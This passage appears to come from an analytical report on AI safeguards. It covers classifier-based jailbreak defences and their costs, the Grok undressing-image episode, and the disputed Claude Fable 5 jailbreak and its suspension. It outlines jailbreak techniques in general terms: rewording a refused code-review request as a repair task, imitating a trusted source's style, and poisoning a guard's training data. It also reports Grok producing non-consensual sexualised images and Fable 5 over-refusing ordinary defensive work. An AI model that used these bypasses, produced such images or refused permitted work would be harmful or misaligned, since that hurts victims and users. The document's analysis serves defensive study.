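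The best evidence on how many hours a fix takes comes from Sangfor Technologies, a Chinese company that sells a guard for other firms' AI systems. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company automated most of its updates to the guard. Staff confirm a new threat and supply at least 30 examples. AI agents then use these to generate about 4,000 training examples, check them and retrain the guard. An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours by hand. These figures exclude the time before anyone notices the threat and the review before release.

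Between April and June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on the other, an attack in a language with little training data, and staff took over. Some of the 14 were new subjects Sangfor had to cover, such as help with gambling, rather than jailbreaks. The system handles only single requests or exchanges, so it wouldn't learn to stop attacks that build up over a long conversation.

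Sangfor's results also show that a repair can reduce false positives. Before one update, the guard blocked 67% of harmless role-play requests in a test. Afterwards it blocked 1.7%, while still catching about 97% of the harmful ones. The training data included harmless role-play as well as jailbreaks, so the guard could learn that role-play alone wasn't a sign of danger.

Attackers could exploit automatic updating by corrupting the training data. *Rapid Poison*, which reports that Anthropic's safeguards use the rapid-response method, warns that this could make the guard block harmless requests or let jailbreaks through. Ming and colleagues keep a human check at the start of each update, partly to make such attacks harder. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a system that searches for newly published attacks and datasets on a schedule, such as weekly or monthly, with no human involved, so it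 would depend on the quality of what other people publish.

### What a stronger guard costs

Anthropic trains its Constitutional Classifiers on examples that a language model writes from a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language that describes permitted and forbidden content. Staff can therefore cover a new kind of harm by changing the rules and generating more examples.

Sharma and colleagues report that 183 active testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking the prototype, and none got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions with a single technique. One apparent universal jailbreak came from a bug that kept sending text briefly after the classifier had flagged it. Retraining the classifier would not have fixed that bug. The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, so Anthropic could not have released it.

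An improved version refused about 1.74% of traffic. Another version, which covered only chemical weapons, refused 0.38 percentage points more than Claude did without classifiers and used 23.7% more computing power. That difference in refusals was about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, too few to rule out chance. In automated tests, the success rate of jailbreaks fell from 86% to 4.4%.

People did better than the automated attacks. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of Claude protected by classifiers that were meant to block chemical weapons content. Anthropic reports that the system withstood five days of attempts, but that four participants got through all eight questions on the sixth and seventh days, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

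For the 2026 successor, Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs. The table's first row is their own version of the 2025 design. They counted a jailbreak as serious if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions in reasonable detail.

| Design | Computing cost, relative to the 2025 design | Serious jailbreaks per million attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers (2025) | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
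| One classifier that reads both together | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then a stronger one | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The final system saves money by reusing activations that Claude already computes. A simple calculation on them, called a probe, checks every exchange with almost no extra computation. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system combines the two scores to decide whether to block the answer. According to Anthropic, the system adds about 1% to the cost of running the model.

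Some of the published comparisons make the improvement look larger than it was. The "40x" saving in compute in the paper's summary is relative to the design in the table that used the most compute. Compared with the 2025 design, the saving was about 29-fold. Anthropic also says the new refusal rate is 87% lower than the original's, using the 0.38% figure from 2025. In the table, which compares the designs more directly, the refusal rate fell by about a third, and the final system refused slightly more traffic than the two intermediate designs.

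The evidence that the final system is harder to jailbreak is fairly weak. Testers found one serious jailbreak in about 198,000 attempts. If the system were as easy to jailbreak as the 2025 design, they would have expected to find 3.7, and would have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Paid testing can also miss universal jailbreaks. No paid tester found a technique that got the two-stage design to answer all eight questions, but experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools.

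### A one-point rise in false positives

Small changes in these percentages affect many people. Suppose a service receives 5 million harmless requests a day and updates its classifier to stop a reported jailbreak. If the update raises the false positive rate from 0.5% to 1.5%, the service will block 75,000 harmless requests a day instead of 25,000.

If the update stops 100 successful jailbreaks a day, it blocks 500 extra harmless requests for each jailbreak it stops. That may be justified if the jailbreaks produce detailed instructions for a nerve agent, but hardly if they produce rude poems.

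The extra blocks also fall unevenly across topics. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers' false positives rose more noticeably on chemistry questions than on ordinary traffic. If 2% of the requests in this example were about chemistry and all the extra blocks fell on them, the service would block half of its harmless chemistry questions. Chemistry students might find the product useless even though most users would notice no change.

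### The disagreement over speed

Google encourages people to report problems such as jailbreaks but considers a reward programme the wrong format for them, according to SecurityWeek. Google says these problems need long-term work, which conflicts with Barton-Cooper and Gleave's view that a few examples can be enough to block a whole class of jailbreaks.

Google and its critics could both be right, because Google is talking about a general problem and the critics are talking about known families of attack. The rapid-response experiment and Sangfor's updates support the critics on those families, but they don't show that every reported jailbreak has a quick fix. All six families in the experiment were already public, and a technique that an expert develops over weeks against a strong classifier may be harder to generalise from.

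The evidence also supports Google's view that jailbreaks as a whole need long-term work, since testers have kept finding ways past each new version of Anthropic's classifiers. But this is a poor reason to leave a particular jailbreak unfixed, because a company can block a reported technique promptly while continuing the longer research.

Other researchers doubt that even long-term work will be enough. *A fundamental flaw leaves LLMs strikingly vulnerable to attack*, a July 2026 article in *MIT Technology Review*, describes a study by Jasmine Cui, Charles Ye and others. Cui compares training a model against known attacks to giving it a list of things it shouldn't do, which can never be complete. Ye thinks there is a real chance that the problem is "fundamentally unsolvable".

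Their argument is based on how models tell who is speaking. A model receives its developer's instructions, the user's message and its own notes as one stream of text, with labels marking the source of each part. When the researchers swapped the labels, the models hardly changed how they interpreted the text, because they relied mainly on its style. An attacker can therefore imitate the style of a more trusted source, and training a model to resist known imitations still leaves others that nobody has tried.

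This claim is about jailbreaks and prompt injections in general, and it has little bearing on how fast a company can block one reported technique. The experiments also used models released in 2025, so they can't establish that every future design will have the same weakness. Florian Tramèr, a computer scientist at ETH Zürich who praised the study, says that companies' combination of training and monitoring has made leading models much harder to attack with prompt injection, but may not be enough for highly sensitive uses.

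Anthropic left its classifiers unchanged throughout the 2025 public test, but says that in real use it would investigate people who repeatedly triggered them and update the classifiers if it found a weakness. How much a fast repair helps depends on how quickly an attacker can do harm. Someone running a phishing campaign needs the jailbreak to keep working for weeks, so a repair within a day could prevent most of the damage. Someone seeking weapons instructions might get what they need in one afternoon. Peng and colleagues accept that rapid response may not be enough on its own when a single answer could cause substantial harm.

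## Grok and sexualised images of real people

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began using xAI's chatbot, Grok, to undress strangers in photographs. A user could reply to a woman's photograph, ask Grok to put her in a bikini, and see the altered picture appear in the same public thread. Many of these requests were in plain language, so this misuse needed little or no jailbreaking. Victims, journalists and governments complained publicly. xAI had the option of switching off the misused feature, which can sometimes stop misuse within hours.

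The most detailed account of the episode is the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), which also sets out the companies' defence. People could use Grok's image tools in three places:

- The @Grok account answers people in threads on X, so its images are public by default.
- Grok on X is a chatbot inside the network. Its images stay private unless the user shares a link.
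- Standalone Grok is a separate website and app, also private by default.

The @Grok account began generating images in March 2025 and editing them about a month later. In May, the technology site 404 Media reported that the account would publicly edit photos of women to undress them. In July, xAI introduced Grok Imagine, an image model that kept faces closer to the original photograph. On 23 and 24 December, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including other people's. The button took users to the standalone website.

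The companies told the Canadian regulator that "adversarial users" then got around their safeguards with innocent-sounding words. That may well be true of some of the worst images, but users could get bikini pictures by asking for them directly.

### From the first reports to the restrictions

The dates below come from the Canadian regulator, from Ofcom (2026), which regulates communications in the UK, and from news organisations.

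| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 December 2025 | xAI and X Corp., which runs X, start investigating, by their own account. The @Grok account apologises for a sexualised image of two young girls |
| 31 December | Elon Musk, who controls both companies, shares a Grok image of Musk in a bikini, and requests surge |
| 2 January 2026 | French ministers report Grok's images to prosecutors |
| 5 January | Ofcom contacts X |
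| 8 January | X limits image generation through @Grok to paying users. xAI says it also starts blocking sexualised images of identifiable people on that account |
| 10–11 January | Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens an investigation |
| 14 January | X announces that @Grok will no longer edit real people into revealing clothing, even for paying users. California's attorney general opens an investigation |
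| 15 January | Canada's privacy commissioner opens an investigation into xAI and widens an existing one into X Corp. |
| 26 January | The European Commission opens an investigation |
| 3 February | The UK's Information Commissioner opens an investigation, and French authorities search X's Paris offices |

Some news reports date the limit to paying users to 9 January, probably because of time zones.

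The apology on 28 December is poor evidence that anyone at xAI had looked at the image, because the chatbot writes that account's posts. xAI answered journalists with an automated message, "Legacy Media Lies". X said that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it. Ofcom gave X until 9 January to explain itself, and X replied by then, according to RTTNews' *UK's Ofcom launches probe into X over online safety concerns*.

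### How many images Grok posted

Grok posted more than 4.4 million images on X between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days. These figures come from *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a *New York Times* article that used data from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X. The newspaper and two non-profits, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) and AI Forensics, in *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026), each estimated the share that showed people in sexualised ways or in very little clothing.

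| Who made the estimate | Images examined | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The New York Times* | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | One AI model looked for women and another for sexual content. People checked a selection | At least 41%, or 1.8 million sexualised images of women |
| CCDH | Random sample of 20,000, from 29 December to 8 January | AI-assisted count of people in sexual positions, underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual | 65%, or about 3 million, including about 23,000 images of children |
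| AI Forensics | About 20,000, from 25 December to 1 January | Count of people in minimal clothing | About half |

The first two totals are compatible because the newspaper counted only women and aimed for a conservative figure, while CCDH also counted men and children and covered two more days. News reports cited by the Canadian regulator put the rate at over 6,000 sexualised images an hour, which would amount to about 1.3 million in nine days.

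None of these figures measures how many images were made without consent. CCDH didn't examine the original photographs or the requests, or determine whether people had consented, according to Particle's *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. Its total could include pictures that people altered of themselves and pictures of people who were already wearing swimwear. The figure for children is an extrapolation from 101 images. Sampling error alone gives it a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, not counting any mistakes in judging people's ages.

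Musk sued CCDH in 2023 over its hate speech research, and a court dismissed the case, so neither is neutral about the other. But the newspaper's separate analysis makes the scale hard to dispute, and the companies didn't deny to the Canadian regulator that such images were present.

X Corp. told the regulator that by 6 March it had removed 126 posts that users in Canada had reported. xAI said it had no reliable way to produce a similar count for standalone Grok, so there is no estimate of how many images people made there in private.

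### What still worked after each restriction

Lawmakers and victims called the decision to limit Grok's image generation to paying users "insulting" and "not effective" (Nolan, 2026, *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*). Non-paying users reported that they could still make sexualised images of women and children in the separate app, according to eWeek's *Grok Restricts Image Generation After Backlash Over Explicit AI Imagery*.

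On the public @Grok account, however, the changes of 8 January seem to have worked fairly well. AI Forensics found that the share of its images showing people in minimal clothing fell from about half to below 10% by 13–14 January. X didn't announce its broader restriction until the 14th, so the earlier changes probably caused most of the fall. This supports xAI's claim that it did more on 8 January than add a paywall.

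The 14 January announcement promised to stop "the Grok account" from putting real people in revealing clothing. xAI also planned to block users from generating such images in places where they are illegal, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *xAI Moves to Rein in Grok After Backlash Over Explicit Images*. Conger and colleagues found that over the following week @Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

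The website's safeguards were much weaker. WIRED's *Elon Musk’s Grok ‘Undressing’ Problem Isn’t Fixed* reports that the website removed clothing from people in photographs when the magazine's reporters tested it with free accounts in the UK and the US. The lead researcher at AI Forensics could also still generate photorealistic nudity on the website. On 19 January, AI Forensics was still finding Grok images of people it suspected were minors, and it reported the images to French regulators.

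xAI told the Canadian regulator that it had extended its @Grok protections to the chatbot on X and to standalone Grok on 14 January, for all users. That is hard to square with these tests. But some users told WIRED that they could no longer make the images they used to, so xAI may have introduced protections that worked only some of the time or reached users unevenly.

Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), published on 3 February, describes the most systematic retest. Nine reporters gave Grok requests framed as real abuse, often telling it that the person in the photograph hadn't consented. According to a summary by Malwarebytes, a security company, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests (82%) in the first round and 29 of 43 (67%) in the second. In 31 of the 45 first-round cases, the reporter had said that the person was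 vulnerable or would be humiliated. With so few requests, the difference between the rounds could be due to chance.

The reporters chose difficult cases, so these rates don't describe ordinary use. The comparison with other companies is more informative, because systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused identical requests. Grok's public account had improved by then, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*.

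Later evidence is more limited. In June IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) covered an investigation that found explicit AI-generated images still on Grok's platform. An image's presence there doesn't show when it was made, so this is weaker evidence about the generator than a new test would be. Ofcom planned its own tests of X and Grok on X for February and March, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok*, but its October update doesn't include their results. In the same month, The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reported that Grok was "still generating" such images, but this appears to refer to Reuters' February test rather than a new one.

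Restricting the generator also did not remove images that were already online. On 15 January, 29 of the 101 sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still publicly accessible on X, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month*. The companies say they had been searching for and removing such material since 28 December.

### What xAI disclosed about its image safeguards

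Before the episode, xAI's public rules prohibited sexualising children and depicting people "in a pornographic manner". A picture of an adult in a bikini isn't clearly pornographic, so many of the images may not have broken the written rules. The January restriction on "revealing clothing" covered such pictures more clearly.

Much of what is known about xAI's earlier safeguards comes from the Canadian report. It was published eight days after the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for the index that gave xAI an F. xAI told the regulator that it had filtered both requests and outputs, for example with classifiers that looked for words such as "child", and had used databases of known abuse material. These measures leave gaps, because a user can upload a child's photograph without typing "child", and a newly generated image won't be in a database of known material.

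The companies had also assessed the risks. xAI considered that people might use Grok for sexual exploitation or blackmail, but rated the periodic generation of sexualised deepfakes (realistic fake images of real people) as a "low" risk given its safeguards. It didn't consider what would happen if many people tried to generate them at once. It also didn't assess the @Grok account separately, because it saw the account as only another way to reach existing features. The regulator disagreed, because @Grok publishes its images to everyone who can see the thread.

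X Corp. assessed an earlier image model but didn't add Grok Imagine to its assessment until March 2026. In that update, it presented the episode as evidence that its incident response was effective. X must also publish yearly risk reports under the EU's Digital Services Act. None of its three reports mentioned Grok as a risk, and one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material on X as a "low risk item", according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026).

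The 14 January statement described new restrictions but gave no measure of how well they worked. In March, X Corp. told the Canadian regulator that its actions had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half. The regulator objected that it didn't know the number of violations before the reduction. xAI gave no figures for standalone Grok.

By June xAI reported that it had also improved its detection of minors and of requests to remove clothing, stopped non-paying users from generating images in the Imagine section of standalone Grok, and begun searching social media for images that broke its rules. It said it was testing a system that takes the context of a request into account. The companies promised the regulator quarterly reports with statistics, and yearly audits by an independent firm. If they publish those figures, outsiders will be able to judge the safeguards without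 making abusive images.

### What slowed the response

By their own dates, the companies introduced the first technical restrictions 11 days into their investigation and extended them beyond @Grok 17 days into it. The Canadian regulator called this "insufficient and untimely". @Grok was posting about 200,000 sexualised images of women a day, based on an estimate by *The New York Times*.

Product decisions caused much of the delay. The companies could have turned off image editing while they improved their filters, as they showed by cutting off non-paying users on 8 January. Instead they kept editing available throughout, and later rejected the regulator's recommendation to suspend Grok Imagine. They argued that suspension wasn't warranted because they were taking all reasonable steps and had added new protections. Suspension would also have taken the tool away from people who used it harmlessly.

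Technical difficulty explains some of the remaining failures. A filter has to determine whether a photograph shows a real person, how old they are and how revealing the result will be, and it can't verify consent. If it blocks requests for bikinis, users can ask for leotards instead. But other companies' systems refused the requests in Reuters' test, so a much stricter filter was feasible.

xAI already had an email address for reporting model problems, and the companies say they knew about the images by 28 December, so a missing reporting channel probably wasn't the main cause. Victims may still have struggled to get individual pictures removed, and there are no published figures on how quickly X answered them.

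Staff shortages may have contributed to the slow response. Vergnolle cites a *Washington Post* report that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, but this doesn't establish how many people worked on the problem in January or what they were waiting for.

The public record also doesn't show whether xAI's staff acted on the 404 Media report in May. Counting the delay from that report would make it start about seven months earlier. The record doesn't show who decided to keep image editing running, or why. Vergnolle argues that xAI removed or never built safeguards for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. The companies say they never intended Grok to make sexualised deepfakes of identifiable people. Settling this dispute would require internal messages from before and during the surge.

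### Findings, penalties and lawsuits

On 11 June Canada's privacy commissioner found that both companies had broken federal privacy law by using people's images without valid consent and for an inappropriate purpose. The companies disagreed, arguing that users were responsible for what they asked Grok to make. The commissioner replied that the companies had built, hosted and profited from the tool, and left the case unresolved because the companies hadn't shown that their new safeguards worked.

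Commissioner Philippe Dufresne had no power to order a suspension or impose a fine. "I can't force them to do it," he said of the suspension, as quoted in FIPA's *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law* (2026).

Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom called X's January changes a "welcome development" but continued its investigation, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*. On 14 October, Ofcom updated its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026), narrowing the case to X's duties on illegal content. Ofcom had found a separate flaw that let some unverified accounts see pornography, which X fixed immediately. Ofcom had not yet issued a provisional finding on the Grok images.

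The UK's Online Safety Act covers images that people share on X, but Ofcom said in February that it couldn't investigate the creation of illegal images by standalone Grok. Retests had found that the problem persisted on the standalone website, which was less restricted than Grok's public account.

The European Commission's case was still undecided on 3 December, according to Vergnolle. By then, a new EU ban on using AI to create sexual images of people without their consent had taken effect, as Simões (2026) reported in *Criar nudez falsa com IA já é ilegal na Europa*.

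Governments that blocked Grok got quicker results. The Philippines lifted a five-day block on 21 January after xAI promised to remove certain tools, and Malaysia restored access on 23 January after X added protections. Indonesia restored access on 1 February. These governments didn't publish tests of the changes, and Reuters was still getting sexualised images from Grok around the same time.

Those who have sued include Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, who filed in New York on 15 January, and three Tennessee teenagers, who filed in California on 16 March over altered images of themselves. The city of Baltimore brought a consumer protection case on 25 March, and the British MP Jess Asato sued in June for misuse of private information. No court appears to have ruled on these claims by early December, but the cases could reveal internal records showing when xAI's staff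 learned of the images and who decided how to respond.

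## Claude Fable 5: a disputed jailbreak and a government suspension

The US government acted much faster against Anthropic than regulators had against xAI. In June 2026 it forced Claude Fable 5 offline three days after the model's release and about a day after officials learned of a jailbreak. Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak, but the company does not appear to have published their report. People who have seen the report disagree about whether it showed anything dangerous.

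### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards. Anyone could use Fable 5, while Mythos 5 went only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5's safeguards were supposed to keep those abilities from the public.

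On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told administration officials that its researchers had found a way past the safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government several times of the planned release and that the government had not objected.

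On Friday 12 June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had a series of tense calls with officials, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, the company received a letter placing both models under export controls, which restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology. The order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using the models, even inside the United States. Fortune (2026) reports that the company had no effective way to check its users' nationality. It therefore cut off everyone, and Fable 5 was unavailable by about 10 p.m.

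An export control is an odd remedy for a jailbreak, because American criminals can use a jailbreak as easily as foreign criminals can. The order stopped American attackers only because Anthropic couldn't separate American users from foreign ones.

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend. On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order, with a new classifier that Anthropic says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases.

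### Whether Anthropic refused to act

The day after the order, David Sacks, co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, wrote on X that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Sacks accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. He said the administration had acted "reluctantly" and would lift the controls once Anthropic fixed the problem.

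A senior White House official told Politico that officials had spent hours "begging" Anthropic to work with them. But *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (Politico, 2026) also reports that Amodei asked for more time and information. He did not commit to withdrawing the model, and Bessent called this a "bad decision".

In its statement that evening, Anthropic didn't mention any request to fix the jailbreak. It wrote that the government's letter contained no specific details and that the government had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow technique. By the time it published the statement, the company had also reviewed a demonstration of the technique and a report that it believed was the basis for the order, so it knew more than "only verbal evidence" suggests.

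Both sides could be describing the same calls, since an official who wanted a model offline that afternoon may have heard a request for more time as a refusal. Their accounts conflict more clearly on how long Anthropic had and what it knew. An official told Axios that the administration spoke with the company for hours early on Friday. An Anthropic source told Axios that the company was told in a 1 p.m. call to take both models down within 90 minutes because of a "national security threat", with no further details.

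Anthropic could have switched the models off within ninety minutes, but it could not have fixed the jailbreak in that time, since the new classifier took around two weeks. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing it as isolated. Outsiders can't judge that criticism, or calculate how long Anthropic took to acknowledge Amazon's report, because the timeline Anthropic published on 30 June omits the date it first received the report.

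The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said the White House also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. That would help explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to bypass and was open only to approved users. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House hadn't raised Chinese access in its conversations about the jailbreak.

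Others suspected a political motive, because Anthropic was suing the Pentagon over the use of its models in autonomous weapons. Senator Mark Warner pointed to the administration's "hostility toward Anthropic" and questioned whether national security was the real reason, CyberScoop reports. Sacks denied any connection with the earlier disputes. The administration lifted the controls once Anthropic had a fix, as Sacks had said it would, which is some evidence that it wasn't trying to punish the company.

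### What Amazon's researchers showed

The people who have described the jailbreak had seen different things.

| Who | What they had to go on | What they concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Administration officials | Amazon's report, and their calls with Anthropic | The jailbreak unlocked dangerous cyber abilities |
| David Sacks | Conversations with people inside and outside government | The jailbreak was serious, and Anthropic refused to fix it |
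| Anthropic | On 12 June, verbal evidence, a demonstration and a report. Later, a review with Amazon and the government | The jailbreak was minor, and weaker models could do the same |
| Katie Moussouris | A copy of the report, which Anthropic gave her | The requests were ordinary defensive work |

Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, has given the most detailed public description. She writes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but complied when the researchers asked it to repair the code. They then took several manual steps to turn its answers into scripts that tested the repairs.

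Moussouris denies that this was a bypass, because defenders need a model that can find a flaw, fix it and check the fix. But Fable 5 had refused the same work when it was described differently, so the researchers did get around a safeguard. Her stronger point is that the work was harmless and the safeguard should not have blocked it.

Moussouris told *The Atlantic* that Anthropic wasn't paying her, according to an excerpt that Willison (2026) published. But Anthropic chose whom to show the report to, and she had argued for years that export controls on security tools hurt defenders. She believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report. Dozens of security professionals signed an open letter calling for the controls to be lifted, relying mostly on her description of the report and Anthropic's.

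Anthropic later acknowledged that in one case Fable 5 produced code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. The company's 12 June statement had mentioned only the finding of "previously known, minor vulnerabilities". Moussouris may be describing the same code when she writes about test scripts, because a script that checks a repair often tries to trigger the original flaw. An attacker can run the same script against a machine that has not been repaired.

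Anthropic argued that the demonstration gave attackers nothing they didn't already have. Every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese one. Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws as Fable 5. In its June statement, Anthropic said that other models could find them without any bypass.

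This is good evidence that the answers in Amazon's report weren't dangerous, but weaker evidence about what else the technique could do. Researchers who test a jailbreak on known or planted flaws can't show that it helps attackers find unknown ones, and if the flaws are easy, weak and strong models will both pass. To learn whether the technique gave access to Mythos-level abilities, researchers would have to try it on flaws that only Mythos could find. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no such abilities, but its published results cover only the flaws in Amazon's report.

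Anthropic had said publicly that the model behind Fable 5 was exceptionally good at hacking, and Amazon had got past its safeguards within two days, which helps explain the officials' worry. The officials felt they had "proof" of a national security problem, according to Politico's reporting as relayed by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. They had evidence that a safeguard had failed, but the public evidence doesn't establish that the failure gave attackers anything new.

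Researchers from CAISI, the government's centre for testing AI models, later tested the original and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both "extraordinarily strong". CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which had issued the order, so its favourable view of the original safeguards is striking. But the public knows of this view only through Anthropic and hasn't seen CAISI's test results. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) also reports that CAISI verified the 99% figure. Anthropic's post doesn't make that claim or give the number of attempts behind the figure.

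### Pliny's claim and eleven older jailbreaks

Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous jailbreaker, separately claimed in June to have broken Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek, Pliny described using several AI agents together to get useful information on subjects including cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. Pliny posted screenshots and the model's alleged system prompt.

An Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that the post didn't demonstrate a jailbreak of Fable 5's safety systems. The company's view was that a true jailbreak would have to bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful help. Anthropic used the word more broadly on 30 June, when it called bypasses that produce only harmless answers "minor" jailbreaks and put every jailbreak reported by then in that category. By that definition, Pliny may well have jailbroken Fable 5 without getting anything dangerous.

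The system prompt is weak evidence of a jailbreak because Anthropic publishes its system prompts anyway. The chemistry and explosives answers matter more, but an expert would have to compare them with what a search engine or a weaker model provides, and check that Fable 5 wrote them. Fable 5 passes some blocked requests to another model, so a screenshot may show that model's answer, in which case the safeguards worked.

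0DIN, a company that runs a bug bounty for AI systems, claimed that eleven jailbreaks already in its catalogue worked on Fable 5 within hours of its release. 0DIN calls eleven a minimum because the suspension cut its testing short. The company sells security services and used the figure to advertise them. Even if the count is right, eleven minor jailbreaks would be consistent with Anthropic's statement that nobody had found a universal one.

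### The safety margin

Fable 5's classifiers block some requests that are probably harmless, as a precaution. This safety margin is meant to keep a minor bypass from reaching anything harmful, and it is why Fable 5 refused to review code that weaker models reviewed freely.

A hypothetical classifier gives each request a risk score from 0 to 100, and requests are harmful from 60 upwards. If the classifier blocks everything from 60 upwards, a jailbreak that lowers scores by 15 points will let through harmful requests with true scores of up to about 75. If it blocks everything from 40 upwards, the same jailbreak will let through only requests with true scores of up to about 55, which are all harmless. A jailbreak that lowers scores by 40 points would still let through harmful requests with true scores of up to about 80.

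The margin works less well if a jailbreak affects some requests more than others. For example, an attacker might completely disguise one very dangerous request while the classifier still blocks milder ones. Anthropic therefore also relies on trained refusals and on searching for misuse afterwards.

The margin also blocks people who aren't attacking anything. In the example, these are the ordinary users whose requests score between 40 and 60. Anthropic gave Fable 5 a larger margin than any of its earlier models, and conceded in the launch post that the safeguards were "stricter than would be ideal". It later argued that the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months while it improved the classifiers.

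The new classifier increased false positives, especially in routine coding and debugging. Anthropic didn't publish the size of the increase. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 tells the user and passes it to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. The Resilient Cyber article reports that this happened while its author was using Fable 5 to look for research papers on jailbreaks.

Moussouris had predicted that Anthropic couldn't meaningfully fix the behaviour, and that any fix would weaken the model for defenders. If the 99% figure is right, she was wrong, in a narrow sense, about whether it could be fixed, but right about the effect on defenders. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she argues that the blocks leave the organisations that most need AI's help more exposed, because most of them will never qualify for Mythos, while attackers can switch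 to foreign models or ones they run themselves.

A wide margin can also make a harmless bypass look alarming. Anthropic had blocked the request to review the code, so when Amazon's researchers got around the refusal, they appeared to have gained access to a forbidden ability.

### The proposed severity scale

Anthropic warned that recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the same standard were applied to every company. Recent theory supports the warning. According to Resilient Cyber, Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, proved in June 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt. The proof doesn't show that the prompts that get through will be dangerous or easy to find. But if every model has some jailbreak, a government needs a way to decide which ones justify action.

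In early July Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it had worked on with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A grader scores each jailbreak on four axes and adds up the scores.

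| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Widely available tools can do the same | Expert-level results with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | A single vulnerability, which scores 0 | Many different attacks |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort turns the technique into a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
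| Discoverability | How easily attackers can get the technique | Confidential, or the product of months of specialist work | Already public |

If capability gain is zero, graders rate the jailbreak CJS-0 without scoring the other axes. Otherwise, the total score sets a minimum level. Graders may raise it if the formula understates the danger, for example because no fix is likely soon or because attackers could combine the jailbreak with another one.

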